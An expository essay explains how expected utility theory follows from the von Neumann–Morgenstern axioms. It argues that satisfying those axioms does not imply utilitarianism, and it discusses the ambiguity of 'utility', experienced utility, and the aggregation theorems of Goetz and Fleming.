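# Expected-utility maximisation, utilitarianism and the modelling of complex values

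## What expected utility theory says and what utilitarianism says

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, which covers decisions from carrying an umbrella to taking a degree in biology. According to the theory, the rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, one gives each possible outcome a number (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. Utilitarianism is a theory of morality, according to which the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, with each person counting equally. A person's welfare, or well-being, is how well their life goes for them.

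Expected utility theory and utilitarianism both call for maximising a sum, and writers on both subjects have called the thing summed "utility". A reader could easily conclude that accepting the theory of rational choice means accepting all or most of the moral theory. Whether it does depends on what each theory assumes, so this section builds expected utility theory from its axioms and breaks utilitarianism into its parts.

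### Where the numbers come from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the calculation with a walker who has to decide about an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry while lugging an umbrella has utility 5, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So the walker should take it. In general, for an option L with possible outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

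EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

If the three utilities change from 0, 5 and 10 to 2, 4 and 8, the walker still likes free hands best and a soaking least. But taking the umbrella is now worth 4, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. The numbers must therefore carry more information than a ranking of outcomes, and the theory cannot be used until somebody explains what that extra information is and how to get it.

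The modern answer is that it comes from preferences between gambles. A *lottery* (or *prospect*) is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability; a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. The notation pA + (1 − p)B means the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, and A ≿ B means that an agent finds A at least as desirable as B. If A ≿ B but not B ≿ A, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B. Some economists treat a preference as only a disposition to choose, while most philosophers treat it as a judgement that explains the choice.

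### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent whose preferences between lotteries meet a few conditions behaves like a maximiser of expected utility. There are many versions of the conditions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use a common set of four, known as the VNM axioms. For all lotteries A, B and C:

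1. *Completeness*: A ≿ B or B ≿ A. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
2. *Transitivity*: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
3. *Independence*: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every p above 0 and up to 1. Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both options does not change which one is better.
4. *Continuity*: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. A gamble between the best and the worst beats the middle option if the odds are good enough, and loses to it if they are bad enough.

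The theory also makes the background assumption that, when a gamble's prizes are themselves gambles, the agent cares only about the final probabilities, however many stages it takes to settle them.

The usual defence of transitivity is the *money pump*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out as a series of trades. Suppose someone finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, they will swap it for B, then B for C, and then pay some money to swap C for A. Each trade fits their preferences, but they end up with A again and less money. Completeness is harder to defend when the options are very different, and many philosophers doubt that rationality requires it.

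Continuity looks wrong to many people at first, because they say they would not accept a gamble between death and ten dollars at any probability. Yet the same people would cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which is exactly that kind of gamble with a very small chance of death. The example therefore mostly shows how bad intuition is with tiny probabilities.

The more serious problem is with independence. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in the early 1950s, and a close variant uses a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, so one option pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and the other pays $2,500 on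 tickets 2 to 34. Here many of the same people prefer the $2,500 option.

The two choices differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay, and within each choice both options pay the same on those tickets. By independence, those tickets cannot affect which option an agent prefers. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the first preference requires 0.34·u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33·u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. Decision theorists still disagree about whether the choosers or the axiom is at fault. What follows holds only for agents who satisfy all four axioms.

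### Building the scale

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how to construct a utility scale using the example of an agent who likes bananas best and coconuts least, with strawberries and apples in between. They assign the banana utility 1 and the coconut utility 0. These two numbers can be chosen freely, like the positions of the marks on a new ruler.

To place the strawberry, offer the agent a strawberry for certain or a gamble between a banana and a coconut. If the gamble almost always yields a coconut, the agent takes the strawberry. If it almost always yields a banana, the agent gambles. Somewhere between lies exactly one probability at which the agent is indifferent, and it is mainly continuity that guarantees there is one. Say it is 0.7:

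strawberry ~ 0.7 banana + 0.3 coconut

Then the strawberry's utility is 0.7. If the agent is indifferent at 0.4 when the same procedure is used for the apple, the apple's utility is 0.4.

These numbers are in the same order as the agent's preferences. An agent who satisfies the axioms can treat the strawberry and its matching gamble as interchangeable, and likewise the apple and its gamble. So preferring the strawberry to the apple amounts to preferring a 0.7 chance of a banana to a 0.4 chance of one, with a coconut otherwise in both cases. An agent who likes bananas more than coconuts will prefer the higher chance.

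The less obvious property is that the scale is *expectational*: the utility of any lottery equals its expected utility. Take a lottery that gives a strawberry or an apple with equal probability. Where does it belong on the scale? Replace the strawberry with its gamble and the apple with its gamble; independence is what permits the swap. The lottery has now turned into a two-stage gamble with only bananas and coconuts as prizes, and the overall chance of a banana is

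0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

The agent is therefore indifferent between the original lottery and a 0.55 chance of a banana, so by the definition of the scale the lottery's utility is 0.55. This is also the average of the utilities of the strawberry and the apple, weighted by their probabilities. The averaging follows from the ordinary rules for combining probabilities, because every utility on this scale is a probability. It doesn't require assuming that the agent averages anything.

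Utilities can also be above 1 or below 0. Suppose the agent likes grapes even more than bananas, and is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of grapes and a 0.2 chance of a coconut. For the expected utilities to match, grapes must have utility 1/0.8 = 1.25. Similarly, suppose the agent likes lemons less than coconuts, and is indifferent between a coconut and a gamble with a 0.2 chance of a banana and a 0.8 chance of a lemon. The lemon's utility is then −0.25.

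### The theorem and the words "as if"

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem generalises the fruit. For a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a *utility function* u, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, such that

A ≿ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B)

Such an agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of u, but it need not know any of the numbers or do any arithmetic. The construction above derives the numbers from the agent's preferences, so the strawberry has utility 0.7 because the agent is indifferent at 0.7. If that is all utility is, then "she chose the strawberry because it had more utility for her" restates her choice without explaining it.

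The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, calls this the constructivist reading, on which utility is only a convenient way of representing preferences. On this reading, a person who makes Allais's pair of choices has no utility function. Realists, by contrast, take utility to be a real psychological quantity, such as the strength of a desire. The theorem is the same on either reading, and it does not specify what an agent should want. As Thoma puts it, expected utility theory "merely rules out certain combinations of preferences". An agent who satisfies the axioms may prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners, or prefer dying to seeing a child die, but may equally have the reverse preferences.

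Leonard Savage proved a related theorem in 1954 for agents who are not given probabilities. He derived both a utility function and probabilities representing the agent's degrees of belief from the agent's preferences between acts whose results depend on the state of the world.

### What the numbers leave open

In the fruit example somebody had to pick 1 for the banana and 0 for the coconut. With 5 and 1 instead, the strawberry would get 3.8, because 3.8 lies seven tenths of the way from 1 to 5. Each new number is four times the old one plus 1. A change like this, multiplying every utility by the same positive number and then adding a constant, is a *positive affine transformation*:

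u′ = a·u + b, with a > 0

Replacing a utility function u with a·u + b, where a is positive, turns every expected utility EU into a·EU + b, so every comparison between lotteries stays the same. Conversely, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, any two utility functions whose expected values represent the same preferences differ only by such a transformation.

This explains the umbrella puzzle. With utilities of 0, 5 and 10, carrying the umbrella is halfway between getting soaked and having free hands, so the first walker is indifferent between carrying it and a one-half chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst. With utilities of 2, 4 and 8, carrying it is only a third of the way up, so the second walker is indifferent when that chance is one-third. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, so the first walker carries it and the second leaves it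 behind. The two sets of utilities describe people with different attitudes to risk, and no affine transformation turns one set into the other.

Ratios of differences between utilities are therefore meaningful, but anything else one might read into the numbers depends on the choice of scale. The zero point is arbitrary, so a utility of zero does not mark indifference to life or the border between good and bad. An outcome with utility 10 is not twice as good as one with utility 5, just as 10 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 5.

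Utilitarianism adds up different people's utilities, but expected utility theory gives no way to compare them between people. The encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* imagines two travellers who both like Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and who are both indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. On a scale from 0 to 1, Bangkok gets 0.75 for each of them. For one traveller the three cities may range from living hell to a dream come true, and for the other from bad to quite bad. Their preferences are the same, even over gambles, so we can't tell from those preferences whose trip matters more. Multiplying the first traveller's utilities by a thousand would represent that traveller's preferences equally well, but it would greatly change any total of the two travellers' utilities.

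### The parts of utilitarianism

Utilitarianism can be separated fairly cleanly into parts, since its critics and reformers tend to reject one part and keep the others. The philosopher John Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, divides the traditional version into four principles. It helps to make these five by splitting equal weight for each person from the principle of adding up welfare.

*Consequentialism* is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcome is. Broome gives the example of a prisoner whom the police know to be innocent but the public believes guilty. If the prisoner goes unpunished, there will be riots and many deaths. A consequentialist who counts only welfare has to favour the punishment if it really would result in less total harm. Some utilitarians avoid this result by judging rules instead of acts. They require people to follow the rules that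 would have the best consequences, even when breaking one would do more good. Broome does not classify these rule utilitarians as consequentialists.

*Welfarism* is the view that only the welfare of individuals makes an outcome good. Nearly all modern utilitarians count animals among these individuals. To a welfarist, a beautiful canyon that no creature will ever see adds nothing to the value of the world.

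Then comes *adding up*. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the welfare levels of the people in an outcome, its goodness is

G = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + …

For a utilitarian, an outcome in which two people have 5 units of welfare each is as good as one in which the first has 10 and the second has nothing. Many welfarists reject this. Prioritarians, for instance, hold that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they prefer the even split. Adding up welfare also becomes awkward when an act affects who will exist. As Broome points out, a policy that creates extra people with good lives raises the total without making anybody better off. Ranking outcomes by average welfare does not solve this, because extra people with above-average lives also raise the average without making anybody better off.

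Adding up people's welfare also requires welfare to be a quantity that can be compared between people. The two travellers' utilities do not meet this requirement.

*Equal weight* means that a given amount of welfare counts the same whoever has it. Broome quotes a slogan of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, the first to state utilitarianism clearly: "Each to count for one and none for more than one." This was a radical view in a society of lords and peasants. But equal weight does not commit a utilitarian to equality. If making a few people extremely well off and leaving the others miserable produces the largest total, a utilitarian has to recommend it.

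The last part is an *account of welfare*, on which utilitarians differ most among themselves. Bentham's was *hedonism*, the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, which he had printed in 1780 and published in 1789, opens with mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". In the fourth chapter, he measures the value of a pleasure or pain to a single person by how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Including certainty brings him close to the idea of an expected value. But he proposed to weigh amounts of feeling, which exist whether or not the person has any preferences between gambles, while the fruit scale is built from such preferences and doesn't require any feeling.

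Broome reports that most modern authors find hedonism too narrow, since achievement and being loved seem good in themselves and not just for the pleasure they bring. A popular alternative is that one state of affairs is better for a person than another if the person prefers it, or would prefer it if rational and well informed. This theory differs from hedonism because a preference can be satisfied without giving the person any pleasure. For example, parents may want their children to flourish after the parents' own deaths, and that preference can be satisfied when the parents are no longer alive to feel anything.

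The Australian philosopher Peter Singer has held both views. According to a short Munk Debates profile, *Peter Singer*, he was a preference utilitarian for most of his career and then announced a conversion to hedonism in a 2014 book. That book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer's *The point of view of the universe*, draws on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick to defend hedonistic utilitarianism. The change was large but affected only the last item on the list. In a Carnegie Council talk about Sidgwick's "point of view of the universe", Singer still argued for giving everyone's interests equal weight.

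### The two lists compared

Preference accounts of welfare bring the two theories closest together, because both then start from what people prefer. Even so, none of the five parts of utilitarianism appears among the four axioms, and the axioms do not imply them either. Consider an agent who satisfies the axioms and whose utility function, u, is the total welfare of everyone. If all of this agent's preferences are reversed, they are still complete and free of cycles. Mixing in a third lottery still does not change their order, and the probabilities that continuity requires still exist. The reversed agent therefore also satisfies the axioms, with −u as the utility function, but wants total welfare to be as small as possible.

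For each part of utilitarianism, an agent can satisfy all four axioms while rejecting that part. Deriving utilitarianism from the axioms therefore requires further premises. In 1955, for example, the economist John Harsanyi added one that ties the overall good to what is good for each person. The argument then depends on which premises can supply each missing part and whether they are true.

| Part of utilitarianism | Claim | In the VNM axioms? | An agent who satisfies the axioms without it |
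|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | The rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcome is | No | Someone who prefers the outcome without riots, but thinks it wrong to punish an innocent person to get it |
| Welfarism | Only the welfare of individuals makes outcomes good | No | Someone who wants as much untouched wilderness as possible, whether or not it benefits anyone |
| Adding up | The goodness of an outcome is the total of welfare | No | Someone who maximises the expected welfare of whoever ends up worst off |
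| Equal weight | A unit of welfare counts the same whoever has it | No | A parent who counts their own child's welfare ten times over |
| Account of welfare | Welfare is pleasure minus pain, or the satisfaction of preferences | No | A stamp collector who wants only more stamps and has no opinion about what makes a life go well |

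## Two meanings of the word "utility"

The shortest argument from decision theory to utilitarianism uses no extra premise about the overall good:

1. A rational agent maximises utility.
2. According to utilitarianism, one ought to maximise utility.
3. So a rational agent acts as utilitarianism requires.

The conclusion follows only if "utility" means the same thing in both premises. Suppose it means *decision utility*, the number that represents an agent's preferences over lotteries, whatever those preferences are about. Premise 1 is then true of any agent who satisfies the VNM axioms, provided we change "utility" to "expected utility". But premise 2 becomes the claim that everyone ought to do whatever they most prefer. Utilitarians reject that claim because it implies that a poisoner who most prefers to poison someone ought to do so.

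If "utility" means everyone's total welfare, premise 2 is a fair definition of utilitarianism, but premise 1 is false, because an agent who cares only about stamps can satisfy every axiom. If "utility" means the agent's own welfare, both premises are false, because premise 1 would make every rational agent an egoist and premise 2 would make utilitarianism a form of egoism. At least one premise is false on each reading, so the argument seems sound only if the meaning of "utility" changes between the premises.

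The confusion between the two meanings of "utility" comes from what the numbers measure. Simpson's forum post *The Difference Between Utility and Utility* rightly repeats a warning from the blog Black Belt Bayesian that "not all utility maximizers are utilitarians". Simpson attributes the confusion to purpose, because economists use a utility function to describe what people do and ethicists use one to summarise what people truly value. This contrast between describing and prescribing doesn't quite capture the problem, since many decision theorists also treat expected utility as a standard for how people ought to choose, and the three-line argument fails for them too.

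### How the word changed

In plain English, "utility" means usefulness. Broome (1999), in *'Utility'*, gives the example of Australians calling a useful vehicle a ute. Bentham narrowed the word to an object's tendency to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", which he treated as the same thing. In this sense, utility is a property of an object such as an umbrella, not the pleasure its owner gets from staying dry.

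*A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism* (Warke, 2000) shows how Bentham's method might work for two friends choosing between photography exhibitions. Ben finds some of Robert Mapplethorpe's work impious, while Geri doesn't mind it. Warke lists the pleasures and pains of each visit and weights them by how intensely each friend feels them. The Mapplethorpe exhibition comes to 6.8 units for Ben and 7.2 for Geri, a total of 14. A smaller Ansel Adams exhibition comes to 9 for Ben and 6 for Geri, a total of 15. By Bentham's standard, the friends should see the Adams exhibition, although Geri would enjoy the Mapplethorpe more.

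Warke invented the weights. Bentham admitted that nobody could state intensity precisely, and economists inherited the problem when W. S. Jevons brought Bentham's definition into economics in the 1870s. After Jevons, they began to use "utility" to mean a person's own good rather than the usefulness of objects.

Then, in the 1930s and 1940s, economists rebuilt their theories on preferences alone. To explain what someone buys, an economist needs to know only how that person ranks the options. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 give the same ranking as 1, 10 and 1,000, so there is no point in adding them up across people. Quiggin, in *Expected utility*, writes that this removed the link between economics and utilitarianism "seemingly once and for all".

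Expected utility theory also had few supporters left among economists by the early 1940s, according to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*. Daniel Bernoulli, who started the theory in 1738, seems to have assumed that a gamble is worth the expected amount of *benefit* it brings. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, calls this assumption Bernoulli's Hypothesis and uses an example to show how odd it is. Suppose the goodness of a day is the number of hours one spends thinking through deep problems in philosophy. The hypothesis then implies that one hour for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between two hours and none, but quite plausibly the certain hour is better.

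Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theorem once again gave economists utilities that carried more information than a ranking and could easily be read as amounts of well-being. Quiggin reports that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that their scale had this sort of normative significance. Broome agrees that nothing in their work supports the reading, but thinks they failed to make that clear.

The economist Kenneth Arrow did make the distinction clear, in a 1951 passage that Broome quotes. If we square every number on the fruit scale from the previous section, the strawberry goes from 0.7 to 0.49 and the apple from 0.4 to 0.16. We can then describe the same agent, making the same choices, as maximising the expected *square root* of utility. The original scale is more convenient, but that is no evidence that it measures how much good the fruit does anyone. Arrow concluded that the theorem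 "has nothing to do with welfare considerations". Thinking otherwise would mean letting people's taste for gambling decide how society distributes income.

In *Between Worlds*, Moscati and Zappia (2024) credit Daniel Ellsberg, writing in 1954, with first clarifying von Neumann and Morgenstern's peculiar use of "utility". Arrow's remark came three years earlier, so the point was available by then.

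Harsanyi took the opposite view, arguing in 1975 that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities belong in ethics because they express how important people's goals are to them. Part of his case was that such a function, "as its name shows", is a utility function. Broome replies that the name is a technical label and cannot support a conclusion about ethics, although he thinks Harsanyi's own work contains a much better argument. Broome advises against using "utility" for a person's good at all, since "good" and "wellbeing" already have that meaning. Few have followed this advice. Broome cites a 2009 paper by the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, who use the word for how well someone's life is going and also assume that the utility of a gamble is its expected utility. That usage and that assumption together amount to Bernoulli's Hypothesis.

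### Decision utility and experienced utility

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, gave the two meanings separate names. *Decision utility* is the weight that an outcome has in someone's choices. *Experienced utility* is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome feels, which is close to what Bentham meant by the word. Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so they have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

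People with normal memories also make choices like this. In one trial of an experiment, 32 participants put a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. They then had to choose which trial to repeat. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and some more, yet 69% of participants chose it. Of the 21 whose pain had eased noticeably towards the end, 17 chose it.

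Kahneman and colleagues attribute this to how people remember. Someone looking back on an episode judges it roughly by the average of its worst moment and its last moments, and mostly ignores how long it lasted. The same thing happened in a hospital trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. Doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination in a random half of the patients, and these patients later gave the whole procedure better ratings than the others did.

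A participant who prefers the longer trial breaks none of the VNM axioms. The preference fits into a complete and consistent ranking of lotteries, with a utility function that assigns the longer trial a higher number. The choice counts as a mistake only if we judge it by how much it hurts.

The experiments used short, simple episodes, though, and people's memory misled them. When Kahneman and a colleague described a long and a short trial side by side, people almost always picked the short one. So perhaps decision utility and experienced utility would match for someone who remembered and understood everything.

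In *The Ambiguity of "Utility"*, the economist David Friedman gives two examples that count against this. He first asks whether it is better for someone who will die in six months to have several months' warning. The warning would make those months far less pleasant, but many people would still want it because they have work to finish and things to say to their families. A friend of Friedman's spent much of his last few months tidying a cluttered house for his wife and daughters. Friedman would also refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, which would give him the illusion of a life slightly better than his real one. People who choose this way care about more than how they feel, and they haven't forgotten or misunderstood anything.

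Kahneman and colleagues do not deny this. They say their measure applies only where "a separate value judgment" makes experience a relevant standard. They also need axioms of their own to add up even one person's experience. The main one is separability: if one stretch of experience is better than another, it stays better whatever comes before or after. From axioms like this they derive that the total is the sum of (suitably scaled) momentary feelings over time. The order of the feelings therefore makes no difference, so a week that goes from agony to joy counts the same as that week in reverse. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems with both separability and this neutrality about time. These are assumptions about feelings, and an agent can satisfy the VNM axioms without accepting them.

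### Four agents with consistent preferences

Giving several agents the same choice shows how little the axioms settle. Suppose an act affects two people whose welfare we can measure and compare. In outcome A, the first person has a welfare of 10 and the second has 0, which we write as (10, 0). In outcome B, they have (4, 4). To introduce risk, we add a bad outcome Z, with welfare (0, 0).

Let w₁ and w₂ be the two people's welfare. The egoist in the table is the first person, and the other three agents could be anybody.

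| Agent | Utility function | A (10, 0) | B (4, 4) | Z (0, 0) | A or B? | B, or a coin toss between A and Z? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | w₁ | 10 | 4 | 0 | A | Coin toss (5 against 4) |
| Sadist | −(w₁ + w₂) | −10 | −8 | 0 | B | Coin toss (−5 against −8) |
| Egalitarian | w₁ + w₂, minus half the gap between them | 5 | 8 | 0 | B | B (8 against 2.5) |
| Utilitarian | w₁ + w₂ | 10 | 8 | 0 | A | B (8 against 5) |

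No two agents make the same pair of choices. The egoist and the utilitarian rank A, B and Z the same way, so only a choice involving a gamble distinguishes them. The sadist and the egalitarian both choose B over A, but the sadist does so because B contains less welfare.

All four satisfy the axioms, because each ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single function, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem holds in both directions. Independence, the least obvious axiom, holds because mixing a third lottery C into two options with probability 1 − p multiplies both expected utilities by p and adds the same amount, (1 − p)·EU(C), to each, so the larger one stays larger. This is true whatever the function is, so it applies to the sadist as well as the utilitarian.

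### Giving up welfare without giving up utility

Andrew Critch, posting as Academian, points out in *VNM expected utility theory* that an agent who satisfies the axioms cannot sacrifice their own decision utility for somebody else. This sounds strange to anyone who thinks of utility as a kind of private wealth.

Suppose the first person is the utilitarian and has to choose between B and the coin toss. Taking B sacrifices some of their own welfare, since they get 4 instead of an expected 5, while the second person gets 4 instead of nothing. But the first person's expected decision utility is 8 with B and 5 with the coin toss, because their utility function includes the other person's welfare. If we had calculated that B gave them less decision utility, we would have had to conclude that we had written down the wrong function.

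Critch calls sacrificing one's own decision utility a contradiction, and for agents who satisfy the axioms it is one. Real people do sometimes act against their own considered preferences, but that is weakness of will, not generosity. The familiar claim that everybody is selfish because everybody maximises their own utility is also wrong, since the utilitarian in the table maximises their own utility without being selfish.

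Critch also considers adding up the decision utilities of a group. Each member gives every option a number, and the group takes the option with the highest total. To stop anyone from dominating by naming giant numbers, the group adjusts each member's numbers to a fixed mean and variance. The members might use this method to decide how much holiday each of them gets, but they might also use it to choose a charity, in which case their own welfare need not be at stake. Critch argues that the members are sharing power over the decision. Critch expects a person's decision utility to correlate closely with their welfare but would not use it as an accurate measure; defining welfare by decision utility would take a further argument.

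### Would Bentham care about the axioms?

In one forum exchange, a commenter who had been defending "utilitarianism" turned out to mean only that people should aim to satisfy the VNM axioms, which they regarded as a weak claim. Another commenter couldn't see why Bentham or Singer would be pleased if people obeyed the axioms more closely, and suggested that people could do so and still make the world worse by valuing bad things. The first commenter agreed, but argued that if the best moral behaviour means maximising some particular utility function, anyone who violates the axioms is incapable of it. The first commenter had already stopped calling their view utilitarianism, having found that nobody else used the word that way.

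The reply is right that if morality requires people to maximise the expected value of some function, then perfect conduct requires them to satisfy the axioms. But consistency may not improve the conduct of people with bad aims. A sadist with cyclical preferences may waste time and money on trades that cancel out. Without the cycle, the sadist would have more of both to spend on hurting people, which Bentham would have considered worse.

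### Putting total welfare into the function

A commenter in another forum discussion gave a better reply, suggesting that an agent that maximises the expected sum of everyone's well-being is following utilitarianism, or at least one version of it. The commenter is right, and the last row of the table describes this case.

The commenter's opponent objected that nobody can add up decision utilities, because they are not comparable between people. This is true, but the proposal does not add them up. The utilitarian in the table has one utility function, whose inputs include other people's welfare but not their decision utilities. The proposal does need welfare to be comparable between people, which the example assumed without argument.

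But the reply gives no reason to choose this function over the sadist's. Anyone who writes down w₁ + w₂ has already decided that only welfare counts and that everyone's welfare counts equally, which is most of what critics of utilitarianism dispute. Even an agent who wants the greatest total may regard that as a personal taste, without thinking that anyone else ought to share it.

Wanting as much total welfare as possible does not settle what to do under risk. Consider an agent whose utility is the *square root* of total welfare. This agent ranks certain outcomes exactly as a utilitarian does, because a larger total always has a larger square root. But the two can disagree when the choice is between a certain total of 4 and a coin toss between totals of 10 and 0. The utilitarian takes the coin toss, which has an expected total of 5. The other agent takes the certain 4, because its utility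 is √4, or 2, while the coin toss has an expected utility of half of √10, or about 1.6. Both agents satisfy the expected-utility axioms. To show that the second agent is making a mistake, a utilitarian would have to defend Bernoulli's Hypothesis, applied this time to total welfare.

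## Treating other people like one's own possible futures

Bentham had no proof that one person's happiness can be added to another's. Binmore (2011) writes in *Jeremy Bentham* that Bentham called the addition a "fictitious postulatum" and compared it to adding apples to pears. Binmore thinks every utilitarian has to explain what utility is, why we should add up different people's utilities, and why anyone should maximise the total rather than their own utility.

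Expected utility theory looks as if it could help with adding up utilities across people, because it already has a rational agent add up the utilities of possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Perhaps anyone who accepts that sum should also accept a similar one over people.

### Averaging over futures and averaging over people

Phil Goetz (2009), in *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, a forum post, made the argument in its boldest form:

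1. A rational agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function u, which already reflects everything the agent cares about in a single outcome.
2. Such an agent is indifferent to how utility is spread over possible futures. Equal chances of 10 and 0 are exactly as good as a certain 5.
3. Ranking distributions of utility over people is the same type of ethical decision as ranking lotteries over futures, so axioms that hold for lotteries probably hold for societies too.
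4. So the value of a society is the average utility of its members.

Premise 2 is true but easy to misread. An agent may well dislike gambling with money or welfare, but u already reflects that dislike.

Premise 3 is the most questionable. To apply the axioms to societies, we replace probabilities with shares of a population, so an equal chance of welfare 10 or 0 becomes a society with half its people at 10 and half at 0. The independence axiom then says that if society A is better than society B, it remains better when the same group joins both. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, pointed out that this is far from obvious, because it rules out caring about how unequally welfare is distributed.

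Suppose someone wants only to minimise the gap between the best off and the worst off. This person prefers a two-person society with welfare levels of (1, 1) to one with (8, 10), because the gap is 0 rather than 2. Adding a third person with a welfare level of 10 to each society makes the gap 9 in (1, 1, 10) but leaves it at 2 in (8, 10, 10), so the preference reverses.

Hardly anyone would bring people down from 8 and 10 to 1 just to make them equal, but more moderate egalitarians have the same problem. The egalitarian from the previous section values total welfare minus half the gap between the best and worst off, and so never favours harming someone for nobody's benefit. They prefer (4, 4), worth 8, to (3, 6), worth 7.5. Adding a third person at 10 reverses the preference, because (3, 6, 10) is worth 15.5 and (4, 4, 10) only 15. The same egalitarian satisfies all four VNM axioms when choosing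 between lotteries, so expected utility theory doesn't imply independence across people.

Another commenter, gjm, agreed with Dai but thought the original independence axiom begs the question in the same way, since real people often want less variation in the outcomes they face. Goetz concluded that we must either become average utilitarians or stop defining rationality as maximising an expectation.

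That dilemma holds only if we must accept or reject both versions of independence together, and there is good reason to think we need not. In Allais's choice between tickets, only one ticket can come up. If it is ticket 20, the prize on ticket 80 never exists, so arguably it should not affect how we compare the prizes on ticket 20. The third person at 10, however, lives alongside the other two, and an egalitarian can compare them. Goetz found the parallel clearer on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where all of one's possible futures happen. It may be clearer there, but it would be odd for the case for social equality to depend on physics.

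Even if we grant independence across people, the theorem shows only that we should rank societies by the average of *some* function of each person's situation. If that function were the square root of welfare, the average would be about 2.2 for (5, 5) and 1.6 for (10, 0), so the more equal society would be better. Goetz could define "utility" as whatever number results from such adjustments, but then indifference to the spread of utility would no longer imply indifference to the spread of welfare, and the conclusion wouldn't be average utilitarianism in the usual sense.

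Averages also cause problems when populations differ in size. Goetz quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's objection that average utilitarianism ranks millions of lives of torture above a single such life if the torture of the millions is very slightly milder. Average utilitarianism breaks the rule that adding the same group to both sides shouldn't change which side is better. One person at 10 has a higher average than two people at 9, but if a hundred people at 0 join each side, the averages become about 0.10 and 0.18.

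### Fleming's theorem

The economist Marcus Fleming first gave a sound argument from independence across people to a sum in *A Cardinal Concept of Welfare* (1952), and it doesn't use lotteries. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a modern version. The main premise is *separability*: if two outcomes differ only in their effects on two people, which outcome is better does not depend on how everyone else is doing.

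The theorem also assumes that the moral ranking and each person's own ranking are complete and transitive, that tiny changes in an outcome don't make its value jump, and that each person's situation can vary smoothly and independently of the others'. At least three people's situations must matter, because with only two there is nobody else the comparison could depend on. Given all these assumptions, we can assign each person a utility scale such that one outcome is better than another exactly when its sum of utilities is higher.

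Gustafsson and Kowalczyk build the scales using Ann, who likes only apples, Bob, who likes only bananas, and Cat, who likes only coconuts. Each always wants more of the fruit they like. One unit is the good done by giving Ann a small piece of apple when she has nothing. Bob's first unit is the amount of banana that would do exactly as much good if he got it instead. His second unit is the extra banana that would do as much good as Ann's piece of apple once he has his first. It will probably be a bigger piece, since the first bite usually matters most. They divide the rest of Bob's bananas and all of Cat's coconuts in the same way, then use Bob's first unit to measure any further apples for Ann.

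Suppose Ann has no apple, Bob has five units and Cat has four. If we take a unit from Bob and give Ann her first, the outcome is exactly as good as before. If we then take Ann's unit and give Cat a fifth, we have moved a unit from Bob to Cat, and the outcome is still as good. By repeating such exchanges, we can turn any distribution into an equally good one in which Ann has everything. For example, 2 units for Ann, 5 for Bob and 4 for Cat are as good as 11 for Ann alone. More apple for Ann is always better, so we can compare any two distributions by their total units.

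Every exchange relies on separability. Without it, the amount of banana that matches Ann's apple might depend on how many coconuts Cat has, and the units could not be added together.

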